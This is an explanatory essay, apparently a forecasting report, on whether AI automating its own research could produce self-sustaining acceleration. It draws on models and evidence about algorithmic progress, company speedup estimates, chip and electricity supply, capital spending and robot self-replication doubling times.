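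In a more direct test, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. People who had contributed to the same project estimated that a 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. This suggests that agents soon exhaust the easy improvements. The agents' results come from a single run on a project that people had already optimised thoroughly, so they may be a poor guide to how agents would perform on a company's newer and less explored code.

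The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite lesson from mathematics. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does well, because both offer many easy gains to anyone persistent enough. The NanoGPT result fits his description of how agents work, but it counts against the idea that persistence alone would produce much progress. How long the easy gains last would then depend on how often new methods create more of them.

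Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains have also depended on larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the loop could produce algorithms that need more compute than is available. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their companies kept building larger clusters. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

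### Delays, ceilings and bursts

Even in a loop that meets the condition, each cycle takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on this time, called the *generation time*. Ord shows that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the earlier example with a feedback strength of 1.3, the twentieth doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take only three and a half days, which is hardly possible if each new model takes weeks to train.

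Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any particular date. If a company produced a new generation every two months, and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the total gain after a year would be 5,040-fold.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model much like Cunningham and colleagues'. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of people each patient infects:

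reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × potential gain / rate at which research gets harder

The potential gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of it survives, because people or machines have to review, test and build each result into the next model. Suppose the potential gain is 30%, half of it survives, and the next step is 12% harder. The reproduction number, which is the surviving gain divided by the added difficulty, is then 1.25, so improvements grow from one cycle to the next. If only a third of the gain survives, the number is 0.83 and improvements shrink. Unreviewed code piling up at software companies shows how the surviving share could fall as AI produces more.

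In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. So fast progress is not evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary acceleration. The delay also limits how fast gains can build on themselves. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a delay of six months, the effect of an early improvement grows by at most 56% a year, however much the company spends.

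Burtsev's simulations also show that feedback can speed up progress considerably without sustaining itself. With no feedback, his simulated AI takes 72 years to get from broad competence to a much higher level. Feedback that never reaches a reproduction number of 1 cuts this to 53 years, and very strong feedback cuts it to less than half a year. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, not to forecast dates. He also assumes that any given approach to AI has a ceiling, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 even with the strongest feedback, unless a new approach raises the ceiling.

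Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing algorithms into parts. Amdahl's law applies to these parts as it does to the stages of a research project. Some parts also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve limits overall progress.

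In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software burst would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on how much AI speeds up research at the start, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They rest on judgements about poorly known quantities, but they show that the loop could meet the condition and still produce only a few years' worth of extra progress.

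In Burtsev's model, improvements also pass between companies through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two. None would sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. An estimate based on a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry, and it would also miss loops in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips.

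### Evidence from inside the companies

The most relevant evidence comes from the companies that build the leading models, and the largest figures are those reported by their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken literally, this doubling exceeds the 15% threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 ECI points apart.

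Infobae reports that METR discounts these polls because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, a labour weight of one third would mean only a 2.3-fold increase in research effort.

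Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam points out that in the same data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the research tasks but completes none autonomously. These shares don't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower because the work it leads still takes time and supervision.

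Tests of research skill are similarly mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Leading models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

Naam notes that in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the company's agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent would complete a project of 20 such tasks in a row about 5% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes. This is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but weaker evidence against a self-sustaining loop, because any increase in research effort counts toward the condition, including increases from AI that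 helps people who stay in charge.

These figures describe tasks and people, but a forecaster needs to know whether the company as a whole is speeding up. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two months later, reached a stronger conclusion. It put the speedup at 1.9 times, a figure that also includes newer models Anthropic hasn't released. For comparison, thezvi cites Anthropic's own recent estimates of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5.

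Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The exact speedup is therefore uncertain, but all of these values are above 1.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and the arrival of reasoning models may have been one of them.

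Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to read it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that revealing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

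Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* add that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but more compute for experiments or for running AI researchers could still have contributed. Either would count as an outside input if the company had to buy more chips for it.

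Anthropic expects the effect to become large. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, quoted by Hyperdimensional, it said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view on possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

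Even a confirmed doubling caused mostly by AI would not show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose a company's staff learn to use AI so well that research effort doubles within a year, but later models add nothing more. If ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress would speed up sharply and then fall back towards its old rate. During that first year, the company's benchmark scores could look like those of a company whose loop does sustain itself.

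## Chips, electricity and money as limits and as feedback

The software loop can run on the chips a company already has. Over longer periods, AI could also increase the number of chips and how much each can do. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, describes two loops that would do this. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Existing factories can then produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, producing more chips.

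Another feedback loop runs through money and is already working to some extent. Better AI brings in more revenue, and companies spend that revenue on chips, data centres and electricity, which they use to train and run still better AI. Until these loops become strong, chips, electricity and money limit how fast AI can grow.

### Longer delays, better odds

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research second and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff's work. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but the tasks are more varied, engineers pass on much of their expertise in person, and results need testing on physical equipment. Production requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

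The delays lengthen in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months. An advance in chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then produce a stock of new chips. A new chip factory, or *fab*, takes years to build. If each cycle of a feedback loop raised output by 20%, a three-month cycle would roughly double output in a year, while a three-year cycle would raise it by about 6% a year.

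Even so, Forethought thinks the slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration once AI has fully automated them. It puts the odds at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. The odds are 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict, which would lower them.

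The odds for chip technology are based on its history. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled almost five times for each doubling of investment, a ratio Forethought also uses. 80,000 Hours elsewhere describes this as a "five times increase" per doubling, but five doublings are a 32-fold increase. Bloom and colleagues use the same record to show that ideas are getting harder to find, but the extra effort still produced an enormous gain in computing power.

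AI might bring a lower return than the historical investment did. That investment paid for equipment as well as thinking, and Forethought expects less improvement when only the thinking increases. Chips are also closer to their physical limits now. Forethought estimates that the present kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, and that chips of any ordinary kind could improve about a millionfold before reaching the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information.

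Forethought describes two paths it finds fairly plausible. In the first, the feedback loops from software and chip technology are too weak to sustain acceleration, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up gradually as chip production expands. In the second, software improves very fast until it is about a thousand times as efficient, then stalls, and the hardware feedback loops slowly take over. Extrapolating from the first year of the second path would greatly overestimate progress over the next five years.

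### When weak loops combine

Estimating each feedback loop separately can miss acceleration that they produce together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that raise one another's productivity, while higher output funds more research. In this model, growth keeps speeding up if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to outweigh the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

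To calculate the combined strength, they put the elasticities into a table. Here is an invented example with two sectors:

| | Effect of 1% better AI software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.6% | +0.5% |

As with the software loop, a sector's growth rate rises only if its pace of improvement goes up by more than 1% when its level goes up by 1%. If software alone improves by 1%, its pace rises by only 0.5%, so its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

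The figure 1.1 is the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, the largest factor by which the table can multiply a set of gains while keeping them in the same proportion. Acceleration sustains itself if this number exceeds 1. When each sector feeds itself at 0.5, as here, it is

combined strength = 0.5 + √(effect of chips on software × effect of software on chips)

The two cross-effects don't have to be equal. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, the combined strength is still 1.1. But if either is zero, the combined strength falls to 0.5, however strong the other is. So a sector that AI depends on adds to the feedback only if AI also speeds up that sector.

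Growth can be slow even when the combined strength is above 1. If both sectors in the example take two years to double at first, each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the first ten doublings take 15 years.

Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity (infinite output in the equations) within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition matters because studies of software companies have found work piling up at the steps people still do. Construction time matters too, because if a fab takes three years to build, only two successive generations of fabs fit into six years.

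Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to money. With feedback through revenue, acceleration sustains itself if three terms add up to more than 1:

- the strength of the software loop
- the strength of the loop in which revenue buys training compute or data, which make the models better
- the strength of the loop in which revenue buys compute for research, which leads to better algorithms

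Their rough calibration put the software term at 0.56. Suppose that 1% more training compute improves a company's models enough to raise its revenue by 0.3%, and that better algorithms raise revenue as much as the equivalent compute. The second term is then 0.3. If 1% more research compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.5%, the third term is 0.15 and the total is 1.01. So a modest revenue response could push the total just past the threshold of 1, even though the software loop is too weak to reach it alone. If labour makes up a third of research effort, the software term is only 0.19, and revenue would have to rise by about 0.54% for each 1% of extra training compute to reach the threshold.

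Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies' revenue responds to growth in their compute. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. That would suggest a more than proportional response if compute were the only cause, but revenue also rose because algorithms improved and more people learned to use the products.

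The calculation also assumes that extra revenue buys extra chips at the same price. This is reasonable for one company, which can outbid the others, but not for the whole industry when the fabs are already full. Extra spending by every company then raises the price of chips until somebody builds more fabs. The money loop can therefore be much weaker for the industry than for a single company, even if it is strong for each one.

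### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent more than $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track the largest individual sites.

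| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capital spending of the four companies, to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

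The first row counts only new chips, but AI companies use the whole installed stock. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that this stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than sales, partly because sales surged early, growing about sixfold in 2023 according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

The usual estimate for growth in training compute, 4.1-fold a year, is well above that. A developer could sustain that growth only by using a growing share of the world's chips or by training for longer. A developer whose training run uses 2% of the world's AI computing power today would need about 14% for its counterpart four years from now. If growth in compute instead slowed from 4.1-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' compute-slowdown model would double about every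 10.3 months rather than every 6.7.

The growth rate for the largest site doesn't apply to the whole industry either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covers 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Because companies concentrate their chips in one place, the record for the largest site can rise quickly even if the total supply of chips grows more slowly.

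So far these figures show no acceleration from the chip loops. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. This is only weak evidence against a chip loop, because the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and any help AI gives chip designers now would take many months to show up in sales.

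The capacity to run AI agents may be growing faster than one would estimate from sales. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI combined these in an index and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. If the index reflects how agents really work, the higher number is more relevant to forecasting AI research effort, which depends on how many AI researchers can run at once.

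### How long spending can keep growing

Companies can increase their computing power by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. If spending rises 1.84-fold a year and computing power 2.5-fold, computing power per dollar rises about 1.36-fold. By this estimate, two-thirds of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from spending. The estimate is crude because the spending covers buildings as well as chips, and other companies buy chips too. If spending grew by only 20% a year and computing power per dollar kept rising at the same rate, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year.

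Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together are already spending more cash than they take in. The first three had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of −$45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with +$36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. In June, Epoch AI had extrapolated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow that quarter, and it did for the four without Oracle.

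The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell furthest, although revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled, as The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports. Revenue is therefore feeding back into investment, but spending currently exceeds it, and companies are borrowing to cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $218 billion in nine months. Finance.ua adds that Meta plans to issue a further $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. When chipmakers help their customers borrow, rising chip sales are poor evidence that AI is earning enough to pay for the chips.

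Epoch AI studied the expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion that year. If the estimate covers the same four companies, spending would rise by about 60%, compared with 84% now.

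The harder limit is the size of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If it grew by 84% a year while GDP grew by 5%, it would reach about 13% of GDP by early 2030. All private investment in the United States, including housing, is now less than a fifth of GDP. So by then, either spending growth will have fallen a long way or AI will have raised the economy's output enough to pay for it. A trend line for computing power can't show which will happen, so forecasts of computing power start to depend on forecasts of AI's economic effect.

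Over a year or two, the input is unusually easy to predict, because companies order well in advance. Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that hadn't started, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026). Published plans have also been fairly accurate. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies' 2026 guidance was at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion in October. Oracle, a large buyer, already expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the same Taiwanese report.

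### Electricity as a limit on AI

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI put the total at tens of gigawatts.

Better chips reduce the power needed for each calculation. The record site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and its power capacity 2.3-fold, so computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, power use has to grow about 1.75-fold a year. Every 10 GW used now would become about 94 GW in four years, nearly a fifth of the electricity that the United States uses today.

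Whether the power arrives in time depends on the slowest part of each project. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. A site also needs a grid connection or its own generators, along with transformers to change the voltage. Suppose the building takes two years, the transformers three, a gas turbine four and a grid connection five. A developer who orders everything at once and relies on the grid opens after five years, and halving the construction time makes no difference. With a turbine on site, the data centre opens after four.

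Long lead times also force suppliers to predict AI's growth. If power use grows 1.75-fold a year, a utility with a two-year lead time has to plan for three times today's demand, and one with a five-year lead time has to plan for 16 times. If growth turns out to be 1.4-fold instead, demand after five years is only about five times today's, and two-thirds of the planned capacity sits idle. A turbine maker or utility that bears this risk has good reason to expand less than AI companies would like, which can slow AI down even when customers are willing to pay.

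Some evidence suggests that supply is holding companies back. The Business Times reports persistent shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity weeks or months late. A Taiwanese report on the delay doesn't specify whether chips, power or construction caused it.

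### Whether power is a limit or a cost

Another view is that AI companies will simply pay for the power they need. Dividing 10 GW by 15 million H100 equivalents (Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual unit of computing power) gives about 0.67 kilowatts each, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. 80,000 Hours puts the full cost of running a chip at about $2 an hour, so electricity is roughly 3% of it. Tripling the price of power would raise the cost of computing by only about 7%. 80,000 Hours also suggests that a chip able to do a knowledge worker's job could earn $20 an hour or more, which would make almost any electricity price worth paying.

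A company that can't get a grid connection can afford to burn gas on site or build solar panels with batteries, even if either costs much more than grid power. The growth of the largest sites supports this view, since their owners have so far found enough power to double the record size every ten months.

But if turbine factories are full, a higher bid only moves one buyer ahead of another, and total supply doesn't grow until the manufacturers expand. The largest sites are also a biased sample, because their owners succeeded in getting power. Solar panels avoid the queue for turbines but need a lot of equipment and land. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a data centre that draws a constant 1 GW needs at least 4 GW of panels. It also needs about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours without useful sun, plus backup for cloudy weeks.

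I think both views are right, but over different periods. For the next year or two, the equipment already on order sets a limit that more money can do little to change. Over five or ten years, high prices bring in new suppliers, and electricity becomes mostly a cost rather than a limit.

Local opposition can stop a project whatever its owner is willing to pay. Residents may object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and a council can refuse a permit. A list of cancelled projects would overstate the effect on AI, though, because a developer refused in one county may build in another. Even if opposition permanently removed a fifth of all new computing capacity, the industry would reach any given level of capacity only about three months late, provided the rest kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Opposition would change a forecast more if it spread as data centres multiplied, because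 it would then lower the growth rate.

### Whether AI speeds up the supply of power

Electricity supply affects AI, but the two form a feedback loop only if AI also affects electricity supply. Epoch AI's records show how much power data centres use and how quickly their owners build them, but not whether AI made any power plant quicker to design, approve or build. Measuring that would require something like comparing similar grid applications handled with and without AI.

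Spending on AI clearly affects the supply of power. Oracle, for example, plans to add 7 GW of data-centre capacity over the next few years, and demand on that scale gives power companies a reason to build. But those companies have to wait in the same queues for equipment, and at first some of the power will come at the expense of other customers.

AI may also directly speed up the work of expanding the electricity supply, but the effect is probably small for now. If a grid connection takes five years, including one year of engineering studies and paperwork, an AI system that did the studies and paperwork instantly would cut the wait to four years. Better designs for reactors, batteries or solar cells could matter more, but people would still have to test them and build factories to make them.

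The formula for two sectors shows how much this missing number matters. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises the pace of AI improvement by 0.5%, and 1% more energy raises the pace of energy expansion by 0.5% and the pace of AI improvement by 0.6%. If AI has no effect on energy, the combined strength stays at 0.5. If 1% better AI raises the pace of energy expansion by 0.1%, the combined strength is about 0.74. The two sectors sustain their own acceleration only if that effect is above about 0.42%. To reach that level, AI would have to speed up the construction of power plants as well as the planning.

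## Robots that build robots and how fast they could multiply

AI could speed up the construction of power plants and chip factories, as well as the planning, if it controlled robots that could do the work. Those robots could also build more robots. Today, a company that wants to double its output needs more workers as well as more machines. If machines could do all the physical work, it would need only more machines, which its existing machines could make.

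Davidson and Hadshar gave the resulting growth its name in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They imagine a network of factories, power plants and mines that can reproduce everything it contains. Machines in the network make parts for other machines, but they don't expect any single robot to copy itself.

This loop could raise economic growth without any new technology. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that in growth theory, self-replicating machines would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research, whereas automated research alone might not. If the technology stayed the same, the number of robots would grow exponentially at a constant rate. That rate would rise only if robots became cheaper or quicker to make.

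### Three stages

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs it. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and the AI watches what they do, advises them as they work and finds better ways to run the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three gains:

- Average workers get close to the productivity of the best workers (about 2 times).
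- Average companies get close to the productivity of the best-run companies (about 3 times).
- People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work (about 2 times).

The product of the gains is 12, which is rounded to 10. This estimate is probably too high, because the best-run companies likely employ many of the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains partly double-counts the same advantage. The third gain also requires tools and materials for twice as many manual workers.

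In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, expects much smaller gains from better management. He cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could remove only about a third of such differences.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, so the loop can run without them. Many of the first robots may be human-shaped because most existing equipment was designed for people, but Davidson and Hadshar expect more specialised machines to take over. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things faster than large ones, much as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

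They expect the robot loop to start later than the software loop because AI will probably master thinking tasks first. They also expect it to run more slowly at first. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Robots also take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

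### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling of autonomous robots in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines. The first compares what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value produced per year

In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce enough to double that capital. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less. They assume that the savings from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of human labour, which this calculation leaves out.

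The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year.
3. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.
4. Rapid growth would require new factories, built much faster than usual, which raises the estimate to between one and two years.
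5. If human thinking accounts for half the cost of making a robot, free AI labour would halve the estimate, to about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, which has a further weakness. The $240,000 is the value of the work while workers are scarce. Millions of robots would lower the price of manual work, so each robot would take longer to earn back its cost, even if building one took no more time or material than before.

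The note is inconsistent about how long the first doubling would take. Its main text suggests about a year, but the appendix concludes that it would probably take "a few years". Over a decade, robots that double every year multiply about 1,000-fold, while robots that double every three years multiply about tenfold.

### An estimate from the accounts of American industry

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed estimate from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and later used it to forecast American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

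Binder starts by assuming *free labour*, meaning that robots and AI systems replace every worker at no cost and in unlimited numbers. Growth then depends only on how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. For an economy with a single industry,

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital

Suppose this industry produces $100 of goods a year. It uses up $50 of materials and owns $72 of equipment and buildings, of which $6 worth wears out each year. That leaves $44 for expansion, so the growth rate is 44/72, or about 0.61 a year. If new equipment goes to work immediately, output doubles in about 1.1 years (ln 2 / 0.61).

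Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries at once, using 2017 tables. He looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, with each producing what the others need and nothing going to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate. If plants run for the same hours as today, the rate also comes to 0.61.

The actual economy grows far more slowly because its supply of workers is limited. More factories would be of little use without people to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital.

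The next table shows how the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* changes as Binder makes the assumptions more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. In the last column, plants run around the clock with realistic breaks for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at today's hours | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
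| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to start work and buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even the slowest of these doubling times, three years, would mean output growth of about 26% a year. That is just below the threshold in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which defines explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. A doubling time of 1.2 years would mean growth of nearly 80% a year.

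### What the annual doubling depends on

The doubling time rises much more slowly than the cost of robots. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If both the robots and the computing needed to replace human labour cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. An economy that reinvests only half its output also takes roughly twice as long to double.

The mix of industries matters more for the first few years. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to about 20%. Binder modelled this change with a simpler table of 71 industries and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two more years to double again. Electricity generation would therefore grow fourfold in six years, whereas a one-year doubling time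 applied from the first day would predict a 64-fold increase.

All of these figures assume that machines can do every task that production requires. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. The estimate can't be used to predict whether or when it will happen. The calculation treats AI capability only as a condition that is either met or not, so faster scaling might start the robot loop sooner without changing its initial speed, which depends on equipment, construction times and savings.

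Binder's estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting their first method, and both estimates use the same American agency's data on capital. Binder did find similar growth rates for other rich countries, so the result isn't limited to the United States. But all of these data come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cautions that forecasts of explosive growth extrapolate models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

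Production methods would also change. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that existing or older methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. Companies could do without the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only for human workers. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of that time in a much larger economy than the one it was built for. Where labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be a better model than a modern one.

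As growth gets faster, construction delays hold it back more. If machines can produce their own value a times a year, and new machines start work after a delay,

growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × delay)

When a is 2 and construction takes six months, the doubling time is 7.3 months, compared with 4.2 months without the delay. Making the machines twice as productive doesn't halve the 7.3 months but only shortens it to 4.9. Better technology would therefore speed up growth less than a forecaster would expect from its effect on productivity, unless it also shortened construction.

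### Energy payback time

An energy system's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to produce the energy needed to build it. This sets a speed limit on growth, because a solar industry that puts all its energy into making more panels still can't make them faster than its energy allows:

shortest doubling time = energy payback time × ln 2

If panels take ten days to generate the energy used to build them, doubling takes at least about seven days. The minimum is less than ten days because panels built on the first day help power the construction of later ones. If only half the energy goes into expansion, the minimum rises to 14 days.

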